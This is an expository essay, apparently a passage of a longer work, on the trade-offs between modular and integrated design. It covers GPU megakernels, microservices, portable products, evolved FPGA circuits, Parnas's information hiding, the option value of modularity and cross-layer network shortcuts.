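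Merging helps most when each operation is short, because the waits then take a larger share of the time. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that turns a model into a megakernel. Across five models and three generations of GPU, its megakernels ran 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast as the best existing system on single requests, with the largest gains on smaller models and newer GPUs. For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on an older GPU, the compiler cut the time per token from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds. Reading the weights alone takes about 10 milliseconds, so even a perfect version would be only about 1.45 times as fast as the original system.

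Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) reports 292 tokens per second on single requests, 1.58 times vLLM's 185. The complete system, which also reads prompts and manages requests, is 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast as vLLM. These are the company's own figures for its own model.

### Separate kernels with a better interface

In all these comparisons, the new and old systems also use different code for the operations themselves, so the results can't isolate the effect of the boundaries. For a fairer comparison, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, split the Llama-1B megakernel back into separate kernels and kept its code for each operation. When each kernel had to wait for the previous one to finish, the split version took about 98 microseconds (roughly 9%) longer per token than the megakernel.

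They then used a feature of Nvidia's GPUs that lets a kernel start, and load its weights, before the previous kernel has finished. The weights don't depend on the previous kernel's results, so the old interface had made each kernel wait unnecessarily to load them. Starting early saved 97 microseconds and loading the weights early saved another 62, which made the separate kernels 5.7% faster than the megakernel. In the same comparison with another megakernel, VDCores, the two versions were equally fast. As with the speech recogniser that passes on probabilities as well as words, a better interface gave most of the benefit of removing the boundary.

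This comparison uses a corrected version of the megakernel. With separate kernels, the GPU normally guarantees that one kernel's results are ready before the next begins. Programmers who merge the kernels must provide that guarantee themselves. Spector and his co-authors used counters in memory to record which operations had finished, but Qiang and colleagues found that a processor could read the updated counter and still get old data, and their test of the same signalling method produced out-of-date values. Correcting this slowed the megakernel. Without the correction, it beats the separate kernels by about 3%, so part of its original advantage came from leaving out a safeguard. The experiment covers one small model on one type of GPU, and megakernels may do better elsewhere.

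Merging can also waste capacity. Qiang and colleagues tested a program that multiplies matrices while sending finished pieces of the result between eight GPUs. Compared with doing the two jobs one after the other, it was more than 1% faster in 11 of 48 settings and more than 1% slower in 31. In one of the slower settings, the multiplication consisted of 128 pieces, which an H100's 132 processors can do in one round. The merged program reserved 16 processors for communication, leaving 116, so the last 12 pieces needed a second round and the multiplication took 7.2 microseconds instead of 4.9.

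Cheng and colleagues found that a similar overlap made their megakernel 1.1 times as fast. But their baseline was the same megakernel with the overlap switched off, while Qiang and colleagues tuned each design separately. Tuning each design separately is a better guide for someone choosing between them.

Some of the remaining overhead comes from the hardware. In the Llama-1B program, one operation reserves 13 blocks of fast memory on each processor it uses but needs only five. The megakernel can load the next operation's weights into the other eight. A separate kernel can't use them, because the GPU won't start it until there is room for everything it will eventually need. Qiang and colleagues propose GPUs that would first start the part of a kernel that loads weights, but they haven't measured the benefit.

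A model's design can also reduce waiting. In Cohere's model, the two main steps of each layer start from the same input, so processors that finish one step early can begin the other without waiting. Cohere says this lets its model gain more from merging kernels than most models would. Designing models and chips together might therefore save more than merging kernels for an existing model and chip, but these examples don't show how much more.

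### Programs that call each other over a network

Network software can fuse operations too. When a packet arrives, one layer may copy it, which takes a read and a write for each word, and another may read it again to compute a checksum. A single loop can do both jobs with one read and one write per word, which cuts the memory transfers from three to two. Network engineers call this *integrated layer processing*. If memory is the bottleneck, fusing the two jobs makes them at most 1.5 times as fast. The loop finishes copying the packet before the checksum can be verified, so the program must be able to discard the copy if the checksum is wrong.

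Calls between programs usually take much more computing work than this. Many cloud applications consist of *microservices*, small programs that run separately and communicate over a network. *Application Defined Networks* (Zhu, 2026) states that a single user request can lead to tens or hundreds of calls between microservices. For each call, the sender converts the data into a message and passes it to the network software, and the receiver converts it back.

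In *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*, a 2023 paper from Google, Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues propose writing an application as one program made of modules and letting other software decide which modules run together and which run on separate machines. They tested this on an online shop with 11 microservices. They first rewrote all 11 in one programming language to make the comparison fair, then sent each version 10,000 requests per second.

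| Version of the shop | Processor cores used | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary microservices | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| New system, modules still separate | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| New system, all modules in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The complete change made the shop about 14 times as fast and cut the number of cores it needed by 69, or almost 90%. But 50 of those cores were saved while the modules still ran separately, mostly through a simpler message format and a leaner way of sending messages. Ordinary formats label each piece of data so that old and new versions of a service can read each other's messages. The new system never lets different versions communicate, so it can omit the labels.

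In exchange, teams can no longer release their modules at different times. Ghemawat and colleagues accept that an application may still need several programs if it is too large for one team or its parts need different release schedules. The shop is also a demonstration application, and applications that do more work per request would probably gain less, because communication would be a smaller share of their total work.

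### Boundaries that exist only in the source code

Supporters of modular design can reply that code can have both clear boundaries and speed, since a compiler can merge modules that stay separate in the source code, just as it merges two functions. In Google's system, a call between two modules is an ordinary function call if they run together and a network message if they don't, and the programmer writes the same code either way. Cheng and colleagues' compiler requires changing only a few lines of a model's code. Cohere's programmers merged their kernels by hand, but they still wrote every operation to fixed rules about its inputs, layout and how it signals that it has finished, so adding another matrix operation is a small edit.

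This reply is right for many programs, but a compiler needs the code on both sides of the boundary, so it can't merge a shop's software with a bank's payment service. It may also need to know in advance how the program will run. Dong and colleagues find the best arrangement of a megakernel before it runs, which works only for a fixed set-up. Cheng and colleagues handle changing numbers of requests by preparing separate versions for one request, two, four, eight and so on.

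Existing code may not suit the compiler either. Google released its system to the public as Service Weaver, but stopped active development in December 2024. According to the project's announcement, few people used it directly because they would have had to rewrite large parts of their applications.

Compilers also can't always find the best merged program. Cheng and colleagues write that ordinary compilers for AI models fuse only small groups of neighbouring operations. A compiler that joins the steps as written wouldn't discover FlashAttention, because it depends on a mathematical rearrangement. Automated search can find some fusions that fixed rules miss. Merging can also add overhead. A megakernel has to reserve as many *registers* (the fastest storage on the chip) for each thread as its most demanding operation needs, even while it runs simpler ones.

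Finally, some boundaries provide guarantees while the program runs. If two services run as separate programs, one can crash without stopping the other. A compiler that merges them has to replace that protection or give it up, just as the megakernel's programmers had to replace the guarantee that data was ready. Replacing such guarantees by hand can be difficult. Cohere tried to let consecutive operations share fast memory, as Spector and colleagues had done, but abandoned the idea because the record-keeping kept causing bugs and took more time than it saved. Hand-made shortcuts also have to be updated whenever the parts around them change.

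### Products with limits on weight and space

A laptop's casings, screws and connectors take up space and add weight for as long as someone uses it, unlike software boundaries that a compiler can remove. In *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) expected products with tight limits on weight, space and power to be less modular than similar products without those limits. They took apart a desk phone and a mobile phone, and a desktop computer and a laptop, all made between 1996 and 2000, and recorded which components were connected.

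They used three measures of modularity. "Spread of connections" is high if most components connect to only a few others, and lower if one component connects to nearly everything. "Functions per component" is lower in a more modular product. "Separation of modules" is high if components connect mostly within their own module.

| Product | Spread of connections | Functions per component | Separation of modules |
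|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.87 | 4.07 | 0.59 |
| Mobile phone | 0.78 | 4.64 | 0.57 |
| Desktop computer | 0.87 | 4.43 | 0.68 |
| Laptop | 0.83 | 6.00 | 0.55 |

The portable product was less modular on every measure, though the phones hardly differed on the last one. Almost everything in the laptop connected to the motherboard, and almost everything in the mobile phone connected to the upper half of the case.

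In both pairs of products, the designers under tighter limits made the less modular choice, but two pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The study also measured the products' modularity but not their performance, so it doesn't show how much heavier a more modular laptop would have been.

Hölttä and colleagues also give an example with performance figures. In an ordinary airliner, the wings provide lift, the tube-shaped body holds the passengers, and the tail helps to control the aircraft. Boeing's *blended wing body* merges these parts into one shape that does all three jobs, much like Ulrich's trailer, whose shell is also its suspension. Boeing projected that, with about 480 passengers and the same range, its aircraft would burn 32% less fuel per seat than the conventional Airbus design that became the A380. But this is the designer's own projection, and the two aircraft differ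 in more than their modularity.

### Why powerful machines are harder to divide

In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2005) argues that the amount of power passing through a system limits how modular it can be. He mainly compares digital chips, which process signals, with machines whose purpose is to deliver power, such as jet engines.

A simple electrical circuit shows the difference. Suppose a source with internal resistance R drives a load whose resistance is k times as large. The load receives a share k/(k + 1) of the source's voltage, and a share

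4k / (k + 1)²

of the most power that the source could deliver to any load. At k = 1, the load gets all of that power, but connecting it halves the voltage. At k = 1,000,000, connecting the load hardly changes the voltage, but it receives only about four millionths of the available power.

Chip designers can accept the second case because the receiving part only has to distinguish a 1 from a 0. A part therefore behaves almost the same in a complete chip as it did when tested alone, so designers can build a library of tested parts and combine them. Whitney says they use ratios of a million or more. A ship's designers can't do this with a turbine and a propeller, because the purpose is to transfer power. They have to match the two, and each then affects how the other behaves.

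Small errors are also easier to stop in a chip than in a machine. In Whitney's example, a chip treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0, so a slight disturbance disappears at the next step. A jet engine's rotor, however, must be balanced to within about 0.01%, or it will destroy itself. Vibration and heat also travel between a machine's parts by routes no designer planned, so it is hard to write an interface that covers all the ways the parts affect each other.

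Machines also save weight by giving each part several jobs. A car's automatic transmission case holds the gears in position, contains the fluid, carries loads and reduces noise. Using a separate part for each job would make the transmission larger and heavier. By contrast, the pins that connect a disk drive to a computer are already much bigger than their signals require, because they must survive being plugged in. Manufacturers can therefore agree on a standard size without making the drive work worse.

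Whitney estimates that about 300 people could design a chip with 3 million parts in three years, while an aircraft with the same number of parts might take 5,000 people five years. That is about 900 person-years for the chip and 25,000 for the aircraft. Modularity explains only part of the difference, because a chip also repeats a few kinds of part millions of times. Whitney's argument relies on examples rather than a measurement across many products. Power also can't fully explain how modular a product is. The mobile phone in the earlier comparison uses very little power but was less modular than the desk phone, probably because it had to be small and light.

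But changes in chip design support his argument. From the late 1970s until about 1990, designers could assemble chips from standard blocks without knowing much about the electrical behaviour inside the blocks. The blocks wasted some space but made chips much easier to design. As chips gained more parts and ran faster, designers could no longer spare the space, and the heat from one part began to affect others. By 2005, Apple's G5 desktop computer needed seven fans, and electrical engineers again had to consider the parts and the whole chip together.

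## Searching for designs with and without fixed boundaries

Engineers can rarely work out a good design from theory alone. They change something, test the result and keep the change if it helps. The boundaries between parts determine which changes they try.

Suppose a product has six parts, and each part has ten possible versions. If the parts don't affect each other, six teams can test their own versions at the same time and find the best product in ten rounds. If every part can affect every other, the only sure way to find the best product is to test all one million combinations.

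Separate teams can miss designs that need two changes at once. For example, a company may want to make its bicycle better on rough roads. Wide tyres don't fit the current frame, and a wider frame only adds weight to a bicycle with narrow tyres. The tyre team therefore rejects wide tyres and the frame team rejects wider frames, although a bicycle with both would be best.

### Splitting a problem too finely or too coarsely

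Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated what happens when designers put the boundaries in the wrong places. In their main experiments, a firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in five natural groups of six. How well a decision works depends heavily on other decisions in its group and only slightly on those outside it, so the problem is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The computer draws a random score between 0 and 1 for each decision under every combination of settings that affects it. The firm's performance is the average of the 30 scores, so a firm that decides at random gets about 0.5.

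The designers don't know the natural groups. They divide the decisions into equal modules and give each module to a team. In every period, each team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that would raise its module's score. All the teams act at once, and none considers the effect on other modules.

With the correct five modules, performance levelled off at 0.680 by the 100th period. With a single module, it reached 0.663. With 30 modules, one for each decision, it fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and hardly improved after the tenth period. Compared with using the correct modules, splitting the problem as finely as possible therefore reduced performance by more than six times as much as not splitting it at all.

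This example shows why very small modules fail. One team makes a square plug and another makes a round socket. Each team notices the mismatch and changes its own part to suit the other's, so they end up with a round plug and a square socket. In the next period, they both change back. If one team were responsible for both parts, it would change only one of them.

The single module lost less, mostly because it searched more slowly, trying one change per period while the five modules tried five. By the 1,000th period it had reached 0.685, slightly above the level at which the five-module design had stopped improving.

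Small mistakes made little difference. Designs with three or six modules weren't detectably worse than the correct one in statistical tests, while those with 10, 15 or 30 were. Ethiraj and Levinthal didn't test misplaced boundaries separately from the wrong number of modules, but the six-module result hints that misplaced boundaries may do little harm, because dividing 30 decisions into six equal modules puts every boundary in the wrong place and cuts one of the natural groups in half.

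In another version, ten firms could also copy each other's modules when those scored better than their own. When copying was the only way to improve, the result reversed, and modules that were too small did better than modules that were too large. A firm that copies a large module gets its bad decisions along with its good ones. When firms could both copy and make their own changes, the correct design reached 0.718, most others reached between 0.69 and 0.71, and those with 15 or 30 modules barely improved.

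Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure of a problem's structure should lean towards integration. But their model makes integration look easier than it is, because the team with a single module always knows exactly how a change will affect the whole firm. A real team responsible for a whole aircraft would struggle to work that out.

They compare their results with the development of Intel's Itanium chip, which involved as many as 500 people. Separate groups designed the modules, and when the project's leaders first fitted them together in 1996, the chip was far too big to make economically. A new manufacturing process solved that problem. But when engineers sped up slow signals in one module, they often upset the timing in others, and a single change could create work for several hundred people.

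Even the single team in this model can't find the bicycle with wide tyres and a wide frame, because it reverses only one decision at a time. Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, repeated the simulation and compared it with a rival model of modular search that performs better. Much of the rival model's advantage came from letting a team change several decisions at once. Fang and Kim recommend that managers who don't know whether their modules match the problem make several changes together within one module at a time, and judge the result by the performance of the whole organisation. Managers would then use the module boundaries to generate ideas but not to test them.

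### A circuit designed without boundaries

Ethiraj and Levinthal's designers had to choose some set of modules, even if it was only one. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, had a computer search for an electronic circuit without dividing it into parts. He used a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a user can change by writing new settings to its memory. The search controlled a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did with its inputs and how it passed signals to its neighbours.

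The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, while a cell responds within a few billionths of a second. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock or components outside the chip. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The search used an *evolutionary algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each one onto the real chip, and played it ten half-second bursts of sound. A circuit scored higher the more its average output differed between the two tones. The algorithm kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining high-scoring strings and flipping two or three bits at random. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the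 voltage that separates a 0 from a 1, failed. He stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements. Scoring the final answers in the line experiment didn't do this either.

After about 4,100 rounds the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and Thompson stopped the search at 5,000, after two to three weeks. He then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells.

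Some of those 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding most of these at a constant value caused only slight faults, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. But holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

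Conventional designers try to prevent such effects. Thompson explains that nobody could design a circuit on paper while considering every electrical interaction in it, so designers divide it into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and build the circuit from them. In digital chips, they make sure each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any other cell uses its output. Thompson's search scored only the final output, so a circuit could benefit from in-between voltages, tiny delays and leaks between neighbouring cells.

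Thompson thinks a human designer would have needed much more of the chip, but he concedes that an exceptional designer might prove him wrong. He didn't build a conventional circuit for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much space the circuit saved by having no fixed boundaries.

### Other temperatures and other chips

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. In both cases, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. These measurements show that performance declined gradually outside the original range, although *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary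 algorithms, states that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

Thompson also loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more rounds of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on other chips of the same model.

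In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) found a much bigger drop with a newer type of FPGA and a different task. They evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen frequency, then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the first chip to 62°C raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

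Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple oscillator by hand, again without a clock, and ran it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz, a difference of about 6%. So even a simple circuit behaves differently on different chips of the same model, and the evolved circuit was far more sensitive to those differences. Ordinary digital circuits avoid the problem by using a clock slow enough for the slowest chip, which means the faster chips never run at full speed.

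Thompson proposed making evolved circuits more reliable by scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit could then no longer rely on a quirk of a single chip. It might also need more cells, since those quirks may be part of the reason earlier circuits needed so few.

The circuit was even harder to explain than to move. Thompson and a colleague later found that it responds to the length of each pulse in the tone. Within 200 billionths of a second after a pulse ends, the output shows whether the pulse was long or short. But every part of the circuit they could measure was inactive for almost the whole pulse, so they couldn't tell what was timing the pulse. A computer simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips. Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly builds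 up or drains away somewhere in the chip.

They did partly explain the unconnected cells. These all lie on or beside the path of signals whose timing is critical. In a simulation, changing the delays on that path had much the same effect as holding the cells fixed.

### When a search produces modules

Nothing in Thompson's search favoured a modular circuit, but natural selection has produced animals with separate hearts and livers. In 2005, the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modularity evolves when the environment changes so that new goals combine the same subtasks differently.

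In one of their experiments, an evolutionary algorithm designed small neural networks whose input was a grid four pixels wide and two high. When the goal was always to detect one pattern on the left and another on the right, connections ran throughout the network. When the goal kept switching between requiring both patterns and requiring either one, the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs. Only that final part had to change when the goal switched.

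This result may be fragile. In 2022, another group tried to reproduce the neural network experiment and got non-modular networks whether or not the goal changed, even when they varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents. They didn't copy the original procedure exactly, and they didn't try to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, which evolved logic circuits. But if changing goals generally produce modules, small differences in procedure shouldn't matter much.

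The group's suggested explanation was that if the goal keeps switching between the same two tasks, the search can find a tangled network that happens to be very good at that switch. A modular network would have an advantage only when the next goal is new to the search. They proposed testing this with a long series of different goals that all use the same subtasks.

A 2013 experiment by Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson points to a simpler cause. They used nearly the same task with a fixed goal but penalised networks for having more connections, and this was enough to produce modular networks. When they then changed the goal once, these networks adapted faster than non-modular ones. Modules may therefore appear because connections use resources, as nerve fibres do in an animal, and become useful later when something has to change.

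### Better results or better explanations

Searches without fixed boundaries often do better when enough computing power is available. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that general methods able to use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually outperform methods that rely on people's understanding of the problem. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation fits this pattern, since the single module overtook the five correct ones when it had ten times as long.

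But more computation doesn't always make an unrestricted search succeed, as the end-to-end version of the line experiment showed. Sutton's examples also have clear tests of success. We can tell whether a chess program won without knowing why it chose its moves.

Supporters of human design reply that tests alone can't justify trusting a complicated system. A program found by search might multiply correctly in a million tests and still fail on numbers longer than any it was tested on. If people can recognise its steps as ordinary long multiplication, they can see why it works for numbers of any length. Human designers develop the design and its explanation together, and when a part becomes too complicated to describe, they rearrange it until they can describe it simply. A search that scores only results doesn't favour designs that are easy to explain, and most of the designs that would pass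 its tests are probably hard to explain.

Both arguments can be right, because one is about how well a system does on its tests and the other is about what people can expect from it outside them. An unrestricted search is a reasonable choice when the tests cover nearly all the conditions the system will run in, or when failures do little harm. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly under test conditions but became unreliable when the room was colder.

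People may also need only part of the explanation. Thompson and his colleague never identified the circuit's timing mechanism, but they wanted to know whether the circuit might suddenly misbehave after months of normal use, which no short test could reveal. They found that whenever the input goes high, the whole circuit returns to the same stable logic state within about 20 billionths of a second. Unusual behaviour therefore has little chance to build up, so they judged such a failure very unlikely.

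## Changing, replacing and repairing parts

Most systems change after people start using them, because customers ask for new functions and repairers find faults that the tests missed. The boundaries between parts affect how much of the system someone has to redo for each change, so engineers sometimes choose a modular design even when an integrated one would perform better.

### Two ways to divide an indexing program

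*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a program that indexes titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, so "deep blue sea" also gives "blue sea deep" and "sea deep blue". It then lists every version of every title alphabetically, so a reader can find a title by any of its words.

The obvious division follows the order of the work. One module reads the titles into memory, a second works out the shifted versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in turn. The modules share tables in memory, so each module's programmers must know exactly how the tables store the characters.

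For the other division, Parnas started with a list of decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and designed each module to hide one of them from the other modules. He called this *information hiding*. For example, only a new line-storage module depends on how the computer stores the titles. Any other module that needs the third letter of the second word of title 5 calls a function with those three numbers and gets the letter back.

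He then listed five likely changes. The table shows how many modules a programmer would have to rewrite for each one.

| Change | Divided by processing step | Divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a new input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping all the titles in memory | every module | 1 |
| Pack the characters differently | every module | 1 |
| Store the shifted titles in full instead of an index to them | 3 | 1 |
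| Sort entries as needed instead of all at once | at least 2 | 1 |

The two divisions could produce identical running programs, since they can use the same tables and methods. They differ in how much people have to know to change the program and how soon teams can start working separately. The first division requires teams to agree on the layout of every table before they start, while the second only requires them to agree on the names of some functions and their inputs and outputs. The second can run more slowly because its modules call each other so often, unless a tool merges them, as compilers now do.

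Parnas also found a mistake in his own second design. The shifting module's interface specified the order of the shifted titles, although no other module needed that order. This ruled out a replacement that produced the titles already in alphabetical order, which would have left the sorting module almost empty. An interface that guarantees more than other modules need prevents useful changes, as does one that reveals too much.

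A good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, so it only illustrates the idea. Its designer also chose the list of changes that the second division was meant to handle. Information hiding confines a change to one module only if the designers guessed correctly what would change. Adding page numbers to the index, for example, would require changes to the modules that read, store and print the titles, and probably to the shifting module too.

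### The value of keeping the best parts

Supporters of modular design argue that it also helps with changes nobody has foreseen, because it creates "option value". An *option* is the right to do something without the obligation to do it. A company that develops a new design has an option to use it, because it can keep the old one instead. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, examines this argument in software.

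Dividing a product into modules gives a company more options. Say a new laptop has a better screen but a worse battery than the old one. If the screen and battery are separate modules, the company can combine the new screen with the old battery. With a single unit, it would have to accept or reject both.

The business scholars Kim Clark and Carliss Baldwin expressed this argument as a formula in their 2000 book *Design Rules*. Suppose the value of a new design, compared with the old one, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Designers divide the design into j equal modules whose values are independent and add up to the value of the whole. To keep the total variance at σ², each module must have variance σ²/j, and therefore standard deviation σ/√j.

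The company makes k versions of each module and keeps the best, or keeps the old module if none of the new ones is better. Let Z₁ to Zₖ be independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average gain, measured in standard deviations, is

Q(k) = E[max(0, Z₁, …, Zₖ)],

where the 0 stands for keeping the old module. *Q* is about 0.40 for one version, 0.68 for two, 1.17 for five and 1.97 for 25, so each extra version adds less than the one before. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* argues that any design process whose results are uncertain beforehand and can be ranked afterwards has a value of this type, provided it meets a few other conditions.

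Each module gains (σ/√j) · Q(k) on average, so the gain for the whole product is

j · (σ/√j) · Q(k) = σ · √j · Q(k).

One attempt at an undivided design is worth 0.40σ. A design with 25 modules and 25 versions of each is worth 5 × 1.97σ, or about 9.8σ, which is roughly 25 times as much. *From Manufacturing to Design* (2007) repeats this 25-fold gain for going from one module to 25, which is approximately what IBM did with its System/360 computers in the 1960s.

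But only part of that gain comes from modularity. A company that made 25 versions of the undivided design and kept the best would get 1.97σ, or about five times the value of a single attempt. Dividing the design into 25 modules multiplies this by √25, or another factor of five. If redesigning one module costs a twenty-fifth as much as redesigning the whole, the two plans cost the same to develop. The benefit of modularity is then fivefold, before subtracting the cost of creating the modules.

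### What the options cost

*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) estimates the value of a modular system by adding up the value of the options in each module, minus the cost of the experiments, and then subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) generalizes the model and also subtracts the cost of settling the design rules, which usually rises with the number of modules.

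Suppose σ is £100 million, and making one version of the whole product costs £10 million whether or not designers divide it into modules. Every pair of modules also needs £1 million of interface design and joint testing. The table shows the results, in millions of pounds, if the company makes five versions of everything.

| Modules | Value of options | Cost of versions | Cost of interfaces | Net value |
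|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 50 | 0 | 67 |
| 15 | 453 | 50 | 105 | 298 |
| 25 | 585 | 50 | 300 | 235 |
| 40 | 740 | 50 | 780 | −90 |

The best number of modules here is 15 or 16. In real products, most modules connect to only a few others, so the cost of interfaces would rise more slowly, but a company can still lose money by dividing a product into too many modules.

The formula also assumes that the company can identify the best version of a module by testing it alone. With 25 modules and 25 new versions of each, that takes 625 tests. If the company can only test complete products, there are 26²⁵ combinations, because it can also keep the old version of each module, and that is far too many to try. The option value therefore depends on having good tests for single modules.

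IBM's experience shows how hard it can be to divide a design into modules for the first time. Designing a computer went from one stage of work to three: setting the design rules, working on the separate modules, and then integrating and testing the complete system. According to *From Manufacturing to Design*, IBM nearly failed at several points and succeeded only because key managers and engineers made heroic efforts to rescue the project. Engineers couldn't have divided the earliest computers this way, because they didn't yet know which interactions between parts they could safely restrict.

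The company that pays for a modular design may not receive most of its value. IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981 with a highly modular machine and dominated within months. By 1990 it had lost control of the design to two of its suppliers, Intel and Microsoft. *Systems Architectures and Innovation* (Miraglia, 2014) cites research that found modular products are easier to imitate, so their makers' advantage may not last. Customers still benefit when other companies improve the modules, but a company deciding whether to pay for the architecture will count only its own share of the benefit.

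### When modules aren't independent

Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, point out that the values of real modules are correlated. For example, all the new modules might rely on the same untested material, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between the values of any two modules. If the total variance stays at σ², the same derivation as before gives

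σ · Q(k) · √( j / (1 + (j − 1)ρ) ).

With 25 independent modules, the square root is 5. It falls to 2.7 at a correlation of 0.1 and 1.4 at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1 it is also 1, so dividing the product adds nothing. Choosing parts separately gains little when they are all good or all bad together. Rodrigues and Armada, whose model also lets a company delay its decisions, likewise find that dividing a product into perfectly correlated modules adds nothing unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable than the undivided system.

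The formula also fails if a module's value depends on which version of another module the company chooses, as with the bicycle's wide tyres and wide frame. Adding up the values of the best parts then gives the wrong answer, no matter how many versions the company tests.

Companies have rarely used the formula to make decisions, partly because they can't estimate σ. An investor can estimate the volatility of a share from its past prices, but most designs have no such history. The model is more useful for showing that modularity is valuable when results are uncertain, experiments are cheap, and people can judge and replace parts separately.

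### What tightly coupled code costs

*Product Architecture* recommends a measure called *propagation cost*, which can be used to compare a program's structure with what its owners spend on it. Propagation cost is the average fraction of a program's files that a file depends on, directly or through other files, counting the file itself.

Suppose file A uses B, B uses C, and C uses D. Counting themselves, the four files depend directly or indirectly on 4, 3, 2 and 1 files. These add up to 10 of 16 possible dependencies, so the propagation cost is 62.5%. If a programmer then makes D use A, every file depends on every other and the propagation cost rises to 100%. A single added dependency can therefore raise the propagation cost a lot when it completes a loop.

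Counting modules or direct connections can miss how far a change spreads. Jackson (2026), in *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, reports that the bank Monzo had more than 1,500 separate services with 9,300 dependencies between them. That is about six per service, or 0.4% of the possible connections, but a change to one service could still affect many more indirectly.

Dan Sturtevant's 2013 doctoral thesis at MIT analysed eight versions of one successful software company's product and compared measures of this kind with defects, programmers' productivity and staff turnover. Differences in architectural complexity could account for a threefold increase in defect density, a 50% drop in productivity, and a roughly tenfold increase in turnover. In 2016, he and Alan MacCormack studied two systems with about 20,000 components each and very different structures. In both, the tightly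 coupled components took considerably more work to maintain.

These differences are large, but they are correlations. Code that calculates tax has to connect to many other parts of a program and follow complicated rules, so it might have many defects under any design. Defects could also lead to more dependencies, if programmers add them while fixing defects in a hurry. Adjusting for the size or age of a file can remove only some of these differences. A stronger test would redesign some of the tightly coupled files, leave similar ones alone, and compare their costs before and after.

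### Shortcuts that interfere with each other

Programmers often add dependencies for good reasons, such as making a program faster. In *A Cautionary Perspective on Cross-Layer Design* (2005), Vikas Kawadia and P. R. Kumar warn that individually sensible shortcuts between network layers can work badly together.

One example is a wireless network in which radios pass messages along for each other. Suppose all the radios send at 11 megabits per second, and only nearby radios can receive a signal at that speed. A message then travels from one end of a building to the other in two short hops. Because the radios share a channel, they have to take turns, and the message moves at about 5.5 megabits per second.

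An engineer now lets each radio adjust its speed to the strength of the signal, so that it can reach a distant radio at 1 megabit per second and still use the higher speed when the signal is good. Each radio can now do more, but the message moves less than a fifth as fast as before, because the layer that chooses routes still picks the one with the fewest hops. That rule was reasonable when all hops were equally fast, but it now selects the single long hop.

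The engineer could fix this by making the routing layer account for the speed of each hop. Routing would then depend on how the radios choose their speeds, so anyone who changed one would have to check the other. With ten shortcuts there are 45 pairs to check, and some problems appear only when three or more shortcuts are active. The speed gained from a shortcut may still be worth this work, but the engineer can't tell how much work there will be by testing that shortcut alone.

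### Changing one part of a learned system

Systems that learn from data have dependencies that don't appear in their code. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google describe several in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). *Technical debt* is the extra work people have to do later because they took a quicker route now. The paper uses the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" to sum up one source of this debt.

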